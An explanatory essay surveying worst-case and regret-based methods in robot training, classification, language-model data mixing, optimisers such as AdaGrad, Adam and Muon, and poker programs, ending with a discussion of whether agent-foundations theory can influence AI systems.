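A 2026 comparison illustrates how closely robustness follows the training conditions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, gave each method the same network design, 100,000 training steps and 20 random starts on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their own method regulates the adversary by scoring it on the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared size of the pushes, an idea borrowed from H-infinity control. The table gives average costs, so lower is better:

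| Training | Normal conditions | Strong sideways force | Worst mass change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Regulated adversary | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

The policy trained on random masses performed best with changed masses and worst with a sideways force, which its training had not included. RARL's adversary pushed the pole throughout training, yet the resulting policy handled the force hardly any better than one trained without disturbances. The differences between the regulated adversary and the best alternative were small relative to the variation among starts.

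*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing 20 algorithms under 220 kinds of change, with five random starts each. Methods designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task. This lead cannot be credited to worst-case training alone, because the robust group included domain randomisation. A version of domain randomisation did best when the researchers altered the physics or delayed the robot's actions, while a method with a trained adversary did best when they corrupted the robot's observations or commands. Each method used its own recommended training budget, so the ranking reflects the whole training procedure and not only the criterion each method optimises.

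### Robots that did better with an adversary

The strongest evidence for worst-case training comes from a real humanoid. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary that could disturb a Unitree G1's observations, motor commands and joint torques, but paid a penalty for each attack. It learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to strike as it was about to climb stairs. Domain randomisation, the rival method, had the same range of disturbances. The robot then attempted each type of terrain 20 times with each policy:

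| Terrain | Successes with domain randomisation | Successes with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 30° slopes | 55% | 90% |
| 16 cm stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all 100 attempts per policy, successes rose from 64 to 90. The three-attempt difference on grass could be luck, but the larger differences on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be. The adversarial phase started from an already trained policy, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

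A robot that can survive a push at most points in its stride may fall if the same push comes just as it lifts a foot, and random disturbances rarely combine the timing, direction and strength needed to bring it down. In simulation, policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with domain randomisation survived random disturbances about 94% of the time but never survived attacks from a trained adversary. Adversarially trained policies survived those attacks about 96% of the time, although they had the advantage of training against that kind of attack. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), an earlier study of a four-legged robot, also found that domain randomisation let a controller withstand larger pushes but did not protect it from learned attacks. Further training against the attacks helped, and the study recommends combining the two methods.

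Lee and Lee's regulated adversary also worked much better on a harder task, in which the controller balances two poles joined end to end and a fall ends the run. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, the poles fell in 8% of runs after training with the regulated adversary, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main rival methods. At a force of 2, the policy trained with random pushes had an average cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the one trained with the regulated adversary. But the regulated adversary did badly when the upper pole was heavy and the lower one light.

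A robot can also perform well on average and still behave unsafely. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer without straining its joints. Domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, both reached 99.6% performance. SPiDR kept the joints within their limits in 84% of runs, while domain randomisation never did. But the domain randomisation they tested had no penalty for straining the joints, so the result is better evidence for including safety in the objective than for pessimism.

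*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) gives a general argument for worst-case training, which is that a good average may be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that count little toward it. Few of the simulated benchmarks have such a requirement, so they may understate the value of worst-case training to an engineer who must meet one.

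### Worst groups in classification

In classification, the states of nature can be groups of data. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the smallest loss on the worst of several groups or probability distributions:

minimise over models θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₖ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. Suppose 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show cows on grass and 5% show cows on beaches. One classifier misses 2% of the cows on grass and 40% of those on beaches, for an overall error of 3.9%. Another misses 6% and 10%, for an overall error of 6.2%. Ordinary training favours the classifier with 3.9%, while the worst-group criterion favours the other, because its worst error is 10% instead of 40%.

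Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) report in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that naively applying the worst-group criterion to large neural networks fails. These networks can fit every training example perfectly, so the training loss is zero in every group and the criterion has nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new examples. They addressed this with strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. Combining regularisation with the worst-group criterion raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

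In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues then tested a much simpler method. They gave the groups or classes equal influence, either by discarding examples from the larger ones or by giving more weight to the smaller ones, and trained in the ordinary way. This matched the best existing methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. With the groups weighted equally in the cow example, the error is 21% for one classifier and 8% for the other, so balancing leads to the same classifier as the worst-group criterion.

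Wald's theory suggests why balancing the groups can work about as well as worst-case training. A minimax rule is usually the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, which here is a set of weights on the groups. Balancing amounts to guessing that these weights are roughly equal, and if the guess is close, searching for the exact weights gains little. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one standard type of classifier, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst group's error when the data contain enough extreme values.

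Balancing could therefore replace the worst-group algorithm and took less computation, but researchers still needed worst-group accuracy as a benchmark to judge the results. Idrissi and colleagues found that knowing each example's group mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. These experiments all date from 2022 or earlier.

### Choosing training data for language models

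A language model learns from a mixture of sources, such as books, web pages and encyclopedia articles, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a worst-group objective to make this decision. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, shifting weight towards the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most.
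3. Use the average of those weights as the mixture for a much larger model.

Step 2 measures loss relative to a reference because some text is hard for any model to predict. A plain worst-loss rule would put most of the weight on that text, even if training on more of it didn't improve the model. Savage preferred regret to plain loss for a similar reason.

The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. Compared with the default mixture of the Pile, a public collection of text, DoReMi's mixture raised average accuracy on later tasks by 6.5 percentage points and reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Predictions improved for every source, including those that received less weight. The default mixture is a weak baseline because nobody had optimised it for these tasks. But on another dataset, DoReMi matched the performance of weights that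 developers had tuned on the test tasks, without using those tasks.

He and Xu describe more recent evidence from robotics. ReMix, a 2025 method, uses distributionally robust optimisation to weight the parts of a large collection of robot demonstrations. It beat uniform weights by more than 40% and weights chosen by human experts by more than 20%. He and Xu also report improvements of up to 70% from instead retrieving the demonstrations most relevant to a task. The studies used different tasks, so the percentages are not a fair ranking of the methods, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from choosing the data carefully by any sensible rule.

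In both DoReMi and ReMix, developers use the worst-group objective only to prepare the data. They then train the final model in the ordinary way, so they need not sacrifice average performance to protect against an adversary.

### How wide to draw the uncertainty set

Many of these results depend less on the criterion than on the uncertainty set, the range of conditions the method covers. Suppose a robot must choose how firmly to grip an object that normally needs 10 newtons. The penalty is 1 for each newton of unnecessary force and 50 for dropping the object.

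| Range the engineer allows for | Minimax grip | Best grip on average, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 newtons | 12 | 12 |
| 5 to 30 newtons | 30 | 30 |
| 5 to 60 newtons | Anything up to 55, including no grip | 55 |

With the narrowest range, the robot wastes 2 newtons on the normal object but drops one that needs 14. With the middle range, it holds both but wastes 20 newtons on the normal object. Minimax and averaging give the same answer in both cases, so only the range matters. With the widest range, a grip of 60 newtons could waste 55, which is worse than dropping the object. Under minimax, the robot then has no reason to grip, much like Pinto and colleagues' robot facing an unreasonably strong adversary.

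*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also warns that, for walking robots, narrow randomisation ranges may miss the difference between simulator and reality, while very broad ones can lead to overly cautious or unstable policies. *HuMBLE* describes both problems. Its Unitree G1 moved its ankles too stiffly on real hardware, so the developers added random terrain roughness to the simulator. Rough ground could spoil the style of the robot's movements, so they introduced it only halfway through training. When Zhang and colleagues let their adversary attack at every step, the resulting policy was too cautious and performed worse in calm conditions than one trained with domain randomisation.

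Engineers can often narrow the set by measuring the robot. He and Xu cite a 2018 project in which randomising the physics was not enough to make a four-legged robot walk outside the simulator. The researchers first had to improve their model of its motors and then randomised only what they still did not know. Control engineers likewise measure their hardware before setting an error limit for an H-infinity design.

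The set also has to contain the right kind of change. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that works from camera images on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, yet had almost no effect on performance.

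## How regret theory entered neural-network training and game-playing AI

Robot developers mostly train for average performance, but the algorithms that adjust their neural networks descend in part from a worst-case theory called online learning. In online learning, a learner makes a long sequence of choices, and an adversary may pick the loss for each one. In round t the learner chooses x_t, then sees the loss function f_t and pays f_t(x_t). The regret after T rounds is

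R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)

Regret, R_T, is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. An adversary can make the learner's losses large, but doing so usually means large losses for every fixed choice too. Under fairly mild conditions, the learner can therefore push its average regret, R_T/T, towards zero whatever the adversary does, although it cannot guarantee the same for its average loss.

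### Playing against the past

Leonard Savage's concept of regret, the basis of the minimax-regret rule, applied to a single decision. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, credits the statistician James Hannan with extending it to repeated games in 1957. Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, that as an army weather forecaster in the Second World War he sometimes searched the records for days with similar conditions and predicted whatever had usually followed.

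An adversary can exploit a learner that always picks whatever would have worked best so far. In an example of Orabona's, the learner picks x between −1 and 1, and its loss is x times a slope. The slopes are −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. From the second round on, the best choice so far is always the worst choice for the next slope, so the learner loses 1 each round. Always choosing 0 would have lost nothing. Hannan's remedy was to add some randomness to the learner's choice, so that a small change in the record no longer reverses it.

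David Blackwell reached the same goal through a more general theorem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). The theorem concerns a player who receives several kinds of payoff at once and wants to steer their averages into a target region, whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are the player's regrets for each possible action and the target is "no regret above zero", the theorem provides a low-regret strategy. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) showed that a solution to either problem can be converted into a solution to the other.

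For decades, few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of his result. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest that his cryptic style and notation are part of the reason. Other researchers published strategies of the same kind in 1992 and 1993 without recognising them as his, and computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered his work in the 1990s.

Online learning came much closer to neural-network training with Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. His setting covers convex losses, which are bowl-shaped or straight, with no separate valleys. The learner repeatedly takes a step downhill:

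x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − ηg_t)

Here g_t is the gradient, or slope, of f_t at x_t, η is the step size, and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Let u be the best fixed choice. Whenever x_t does worse than u, convexity guarantees that downhill is at least partly in the direction of u, so a small enough step brings x closer to u. This cannot go on forever, which limits the total excess loss. If the region has width D and no gradient is larger than G,

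R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Larger steps reduce the first term but increase the second. Their sum is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which gives R_T ≤ DG√T. With D = 2, G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the total regret is at most 200, or 0.02 per round.

In training, f_t is the model's loss on the t-th batch of examples, and x is the model's list of adjustable parameters. A regret guarantee that holds for every sequence of batches also holds for random ones. For convex losses, low average regret implies that the average of the learner's choices will do nearly as well on new data as the best fixed parameters. Theorems proved by imagining an adversary therefore apply to ordinary training, where nobody picks the batches to cause harm.

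### AdaGrad's step sizes

Zinkevich's method uses one step size for every parameter. This is wasteful when, for example, a text classifier has one parameter per word, because a rare word may be very informative but gives the learner few chances to adjust its parameter. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, looked for the best way to scale each parameter separately. They took the part of the regret bound that depends on the gradients and minimised it:

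minimise Σᵢ (Σ_t g²_{t,i})/sᵢ, with Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ c

A large sᵢ means small steps for parameter i, and the limit c prevents the learner from shrinking all the steps simultaneously. In the solution, sᵢ is proportional to the square root of the sum of parameter i's squared gradients.

Suppose one word appears 10,000 times and another 100 times, each time with a gradient of 1. If c = 2 and both words have s = 1, the expression equals 10,100. The square roots are 100 and 10, so the best values of s are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the expression falls to 6,050. The learner cannot know future gradients, but Duchi and colleagues proved that using the sum so far at most doubles this part of the bound. The resulting method, AdaGrad, is

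x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} − ηg_{t,i}/√(g²_{1,i} + … + g²_{t,i})

By the end, the rare word's steps are ten times as large as the common word's.

There is good evidence that the theory determined this rule. An earlier method, AROW, also adapted to each feature but did not take the square root. Duchi and colleagues describe the root as "a consequence of our formal analysis". They also derived a version that allows for correlations between parameters, but it requires the square root of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. They expected it to be practical only up to a few thousand parameters.

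### Adam and its regret bound

AdaGrad's sum never falls, so its steps keep shrinking. If a parameter's gradient stays at 1, its step after 10,000 rounds is only η/100. This suits convex problems, but researchers found that it slowed the training of neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In 2012 Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton replaced the sum with a fading average in RMSProp, which they described in an online course. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined a similar average with momentum, a fading average of the gradients themselves:

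m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − αm_t/(√v_t + ε)

The full method also corrects for m and v starting at zero. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The suggested settings were β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

Adam has a practical advantage that does not depend on any regret bound. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes both m and √v 100 times larger, so the step stays the same. Steps are rarely much larger than α, so engineers can guess a suitable α before they know the scale of the gradients.

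Kingma and Ba also presented a theorem that Adam's regret on convex problems grows no faster than √T. They acknowledged that it did not apply to neural networks and relied on experiments there. The theorem also required α to shrink and β₁ to decay towards zero, while their recommended settings held both constant, so even a correct proof would not have covered Adam as most people used it.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, that the proof was wrong because it assumed that Adam's effective step size never increases. That assumption holds for AdaGrad, which divides by a sum of squares that can only grow. Adam replaces the sum with an average, which keeps the steps from shrinking too fast but also lets them grow again as a large gradient fades from the average.

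### Three steps that send Adam the wrong way

Reddi and colleagues showed that the theorem itself was false, using a problem with one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx in every third round and −x in the other two, with C greater than 2. Over three rounds the losses total (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 (the value the proof uses for this C), v settles into a cycle of 8.21 just after the large gradient, then 1.72, then 1.07. The table gives the resulting movements as multiples of α, ignoring its gradual decline. Negative numbers are movements towards the best point.

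| Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | −1.00 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam divides the large gradient by a large number and the small ones by much smaller numbers, so the two small gradients together move the parameter further in the wrong direction than the large one moves it in the right direction. The parameter drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval, and regret grows by 2 every three rounds.

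Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, in the last column, as a repair. It divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one, so its effective step can't grow. In their experiments it did better than Adam on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and it reached a lower training loss on a small image-recognition network.

With the recommended settings, Adam solves this problem because v hardly changes within three rounds. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes all the usual ones, Adam fails on some other sequence. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam failed when the gradient was 1,010 in every 101st round and −10 in the rest. The large gradients are so rare that each has mostly faded from the average before the next arrives.

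Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, have since removed the restriction on the settings by using the three-round pattern with C only slightly above 2. Their theorem shows that no choice of fixed settings makes Adam safe against every sequence. At Adam's recommended settings, however, this pattern causes almost no regret. The formulas in their proof require C to be below about 2.00005 at those settings, and the resulting regret is less than 0.00004 per round.

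### Why engineers kept Adam

AMSGrad did not displace Adam. Heilman and Mohanty write that Adam still appears to be more widely used, and that the paper introducing Adam has nearly 250,000 citations. They quote training settings showing that the language models BERT and GPT-3 used Adam, while Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

These settings are further evidence that engineers did not act on the counterexample. Reddi and colleagues thought it helped explain why a large β₂ is advisable, since a longer average limits changes in step size. BERT's developers used 0.999, but the developers of the three later models used 0.95, which averages over only about 20 steps. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 teams also clipped their gradients, scaling down any whose overall size exceeded 1. Clipping makes even plain gradient descent fail on the three-round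 problem, because it reduces the slope of 3 to 1, and the two steps in the wrong direction then outweigh the one in the right direction. The engineers evidently worried more about an unusual batch disrupting an expensive run than about losing the batch's information.

This worked partly because engineers tune Adam's settings to data they already have, whereas in the theorem's proof an adversary designs the losses after the settings are fixed. Heilman and Mohanty cite work showing that, with the problem fixed in advance, suitable values of β₁ and β₂ let Adam converge. Engineers can also watch the loss during training and change the settings if it stops falling.

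Orabona warns against relying on such tests, because "fixed datasets are not adversarial" and a method that passes them may still fail on other sequences. His warning is right for someone who needs an online guarantee, such as a bidder whose rivals react to each bid, but a developer training on a fixed collection of text does not need one. Still, the counterexample is not limited to adversarial data, since both Reddi and colleagues and Heilman and Mohanty also give versions with random losses.

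AMSGrad also offered limited security. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that its proof was faulty too, because it treated changing settings as equal, and they supplied a new one. On non-convex problems, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives simple cases in which AMSGrad can settle at a local maximum, the top of a hill in the loss. A developer who switched to AMSGrad would have gained a guarantee for convex problems but would still have been uncertain how it would behave on neural networks.

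Regret analysis helped researchers develop new training methods, but its guarantees had little influence on which method engineers chose. The analysis led Duchi and colleagues to divide each gradient by the square root of its accumulated past squares, and Adam kept that form. Engineers at the French space agency similarly used H-infinity methods to design controllers, then checked them mainly by simulation.

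Theorists have kept looking for a guarantee that applies to Adam as people use it. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) treats each movement of the parameters, rather than their position, as the learner's choice. It measures a discounted regret, in which older losses count for less, much as older gradients do in Adam's averages. A conversion theorem then uses a bound on this regret to show that, on non-convex problems, Adam gets close to points where the loss is nearly flat. This guarantee is weaker than finding the best parameters, and it came more than ten years after Adam, much as stability proofs for predictive control came after refineries had adopted the method.

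### From Shampoo to Muon

AdaGrad's impractical full-matrix version led to another family of optimisers. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, one of AdaGrad's inventors, published Shampoo. A network stores most of its parameters in matrices, and a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Full-matrix AdaGrad would need a table with a trillion entries to scale its gradient. Shampoo uses two tables with a million entries each, one for the rows and one for the columns:

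L_t = L_{t−1} + G_tG_tᵀ

R_t = R_{t−1} + G_tᵀG_t

W_{t+1} = W_t − ηL_t^(−1/4) G_t R_t^(−1/4)

where W is the parameter matrix and G its gradient. Its inventors proved a regret bound for convex losses, so Shampoo owes a great deal to the theory. SOAP, a later method, runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo's two tables define.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more loosely connected to regret theory. It keeps a momentum matrix and, before each step, makes all its independent directions equally strong. If the momentum is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths, Muon replaces it with UVᵀ. Directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both get strength 1, whereas gradient descent would move 100 times as far along the first as along the second. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplications. *MUON+* (2026) uses five rounds and adds a further normalisation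 step.

Shampoo becomes almost the same method as Muon if its tables contain only the latest gradient. With L = GGᵀ and R = GᵀG, the product L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) is UVᵀ. But one can also derive Muon without regret, as the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given limit on how much the matrix can stretch any input. Jordan and colleagues developed it in timed contests to train a small language model. Muon also fails on Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample. With a single parameter, it uses only the sign of the momentum, so for C close enough to 2 it takes one step in the right direction and two in the wrong one.

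| Optimiser | Scaling of the gradient | Debt to regret analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | Root of each parameter's summed squares | Derived by minimising a regret bound |
| Adam, AdamW | Root of a fading average of squares | AdaGrad's form, without a valid general bound |
| Shampoo | Row and column tables for each matrix | Approximates full AdaGrad, with its own bound |
| Muon | Equal strength in every direction | Related to Shampoo, but derivable without regret |

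By 2026 developers were using Muon to train large models, usually alongside AdamW. Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025. The developers of Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese language models, used Muon for the attention and feed-forward matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and normalisation layers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that they chose this combination after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the size of the gradient varied much less than with AdamW alone (a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191). They also cited other teams' experience, but did not give a regret bound as a reason.

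Published reports come mostly from developers of open models, so they are weak evidence about the leading closed models, whose makers seldom disclose their optimisers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) continues the effort to use these methods in larger training runs. An optimiser is easier to replace than an aircraft's controller, because a team can test a new one on a small model and needs no regulator's approval. A method with little theory behind it can therefore spread within a year or two.

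### Poker and a real opponent

Minimax suits two-player poker far better than it does most engineering problems. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so the opponent is trying to produce the worst case. The rules also specify every possible card and bet, so there is no model uncertainty and no need to decide how wide the uncertainty set should be. A minimax strategy guarantees the value of the game, which is the most any strategy can guarantee.

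Bluffing in poker illustrates such a guarantee. Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the last round. Calling costs the opponent 100 and wins 200 if the bet is a bluff. If exactly one bet in three is a bluff, calling gains (1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 100 = 0 on average, so the opponent cannot profit by calling or folding. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling.

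Regret can be used to find these frequencies without working them out by hand. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) describes a rule called regret matching, which is justified using Blackwell's theorem. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring negative values. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock, the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

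When two such players face each other many times, their average strategies approach minimax play. Suppose player 1 has won u points per game on average and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no strategy could win player 1 more than u + ε per game against player 2's average play, and no strategy of player 2's could hold player 1's average play below u − ε. Player 1's average strategy is therefore within 2ε of the best possible guarantee. A computer can play both sides, so it can learn without human games.

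A complete poker strategy specifies an action for every hand and every sequence of bets, so there are far too many strategies to track a regret for each. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich, the inventor of online gradient descent, and three colleagues at the University of Alberta solved this problem with counterfactual regret minimisation. The computer repeats four steps:

1. It plays both sides of the game with their current strategies.
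2. At each decision point, defined by a player's own cards and the bets so far, it calculates how much better each action would have done.
3. It weights this regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it.
4. It updates the probabilities at that point by regret matching.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point. A program can therefore reduce regret at each decision point separately and still approach a minimax strategy for the whole game. Unlike Adam's theorem, this one applies to the problem the program's developers wanted to solve.

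In 2015 an Alberta team used a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the computed strategy. No-limit hold'em is much larger because it allows many more bet sizes. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the two-player version by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Its developers used counterfactual regret minimisation to compute an overall strategy for a simplified game, and the program then solved the later part of each hand in more detail during play. The regret theorem was therefore essential to Libratus,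 but the full game was still too large to solve.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, the minimax argument no longer holds, because one opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent instead of the program. Low regret therefore does not protect a player from losing. Pluribus still learned its basic strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, in eight days on a single server. Because no theorem guaranteed that it would not lose, its developers tested it against professionals, five at a time, and it won by about five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands.

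## Arguments over whether agent foundations can influence AI systems

Libratus's developers used regret theory by running it as an algorithm. Researchers in agent foundations mostly prove theorems about agents that nobody could build, and many of them do not expect engineers to turn those theorems into code. Their case for influencing AI systems therefore has more steps than the case for a new poker program. It has four premises:

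1. Capable AI systems will have features that a theory of idealised agents describes, however engineers build them.
2. People cannot detect or fix some dangerous failures without clearer concepts than they have now.
3. The theory can mature in time.
4. Somebody will carry it into engineering.

The case needs all four premises to be true, so small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole case about a 24% chance (0.7⁴).

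### Four routes to influence

Much of this research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called its central part "highly reliable agent design". Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that its supporters had sometimes been ambiguous about how it would make AI safer. There are four plausible routes, each with a counterpart in control engineering:

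- An algorithm to build in, like the Kalman filter. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, expected that people would eventually "be able to build agents from the ground up", though this was not necessarily the aim of his own work.
- An impossibility result or a benchmark, like George Zames's proof that some plants limit what any controller can achieve. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal score for how well an agent would do in the real world.
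- Concepts that guide testing and training, like the stability margin. John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, hopes for definitions of "goal" and "optimiser" exact enough to inspect a trained system for goals its developers did not intend.
- Trained people, like the consultants who connected MIT with Honeywell. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), which MIRI published, features a researcher who hopes that a simple problem will help her colleagues become "the sort of people who could plot out a Moon launch".

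Most of these authors rely mainly on the third route, so they often don't aim to build a decision theory into an AI. Soares and Fallenstein think that a theory too idealised to implement could still help people design and evaluate practical methods. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a machine's steps are predetermined and an opponent's moves are not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search every possible sequence of moves and replies. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 600 trillion possible sequences of ten moves, so no computer can search to the end of the game. But programmers could now treat a practical chess program as an approximation to a solution they understood.

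Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining a world that has aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian physics. A researcher there studies how fast an ideal cannonball would have to travel to circle an airless, perfectly round Earth, and a critic objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. The required speed is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. This is about 7.9 kilometres per second, far too fast for a cannon but roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

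The dialogue is persuasive partly because readers know that Newton's theory exists and works, but critics doubt that a comparable theory of agency exists. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that orbital theory was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because engineers had many other problems to solve.

The third route also requires concepts precise enough for others to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of work, as physics supports orbital mechanics, which supports spacecraft design. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects that MIRI's theories won't be this precise. An engineer two steps away from a loose concept may be unable to tell when it applies, even if it helps the person who invented it.

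### Whether real AI systems will fit the theory

Traditional models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world. Such an agent has no known function that turns its actions into outcomes. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, but an agent with n bits of memory cannot store every detail of a world that contains those n bits and at least one more. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object with parts that people can modify and that may pursue conflicting goals.

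This is as true of a neural network as of a hand-written program, so the first premise is hard to deny in its weakest form. But a thermostat is also part of its environment, and engineers don't need a theory of embedded agency to build one. The premise matters only if these features cause trouble in capable systems. Nate Soares of MIRI gives the example of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. A system can know the rules of chess without knowing who will win from a given position, and any system that plans in the real world will have many such gaps.

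A stronger version of the premise is that capable systems will behave as if they had consistent goals. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, so it has lost 3 and holds the item it started with. Theorists infer that capable systems will tend to lose such inconsistencies and resemble the expected-utility maximiser in Leonard Savage's theorem. But the loss occurs only if someone offers these trades and the system keeps accepting them, so the argument does not show how consistent a real system will be. A critic who replied to Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* noted that people fit the agent model in some ways and not in others, and wanted the field to work out which ways those are.

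Other sceptics doubt that a compact theory of intelligence exists. Physicists can define momentum in one equation, but biologists cannot calculate an organism's evolutionary fitness from a few basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, an elegant theory of it may leave out most of what matters. Rice and Manheim cite a summary of the views of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. The summary includes reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy".

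Defenders can reply that biologists do prove useful results about fitness using models with unrealistic assumptions, such as perfectly separate generations. Demski has said that he doesn't believe in a "true decision theory out there in the world" and works on the subject because he is still confused about agency. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used to be a prominent sceptic but has largely changed his mind. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he now argues that the same principles apply to agents of every size, which would let alignment researchers learn from economics, sociology and politics in their technical work. His change of mind is a reason to take the premise seriously, but not evidence that anyone has found the principles.

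Foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as chatbots, raise a further doubt. A language model learns to continue text and can imitate many characters with different aims, so it is unclear which character the theory would describe. This objection is weaker now that developers often run these models as agents on long tasks, but a system can finish a long programming task without the single stable set of goals that many of the theorems assume.

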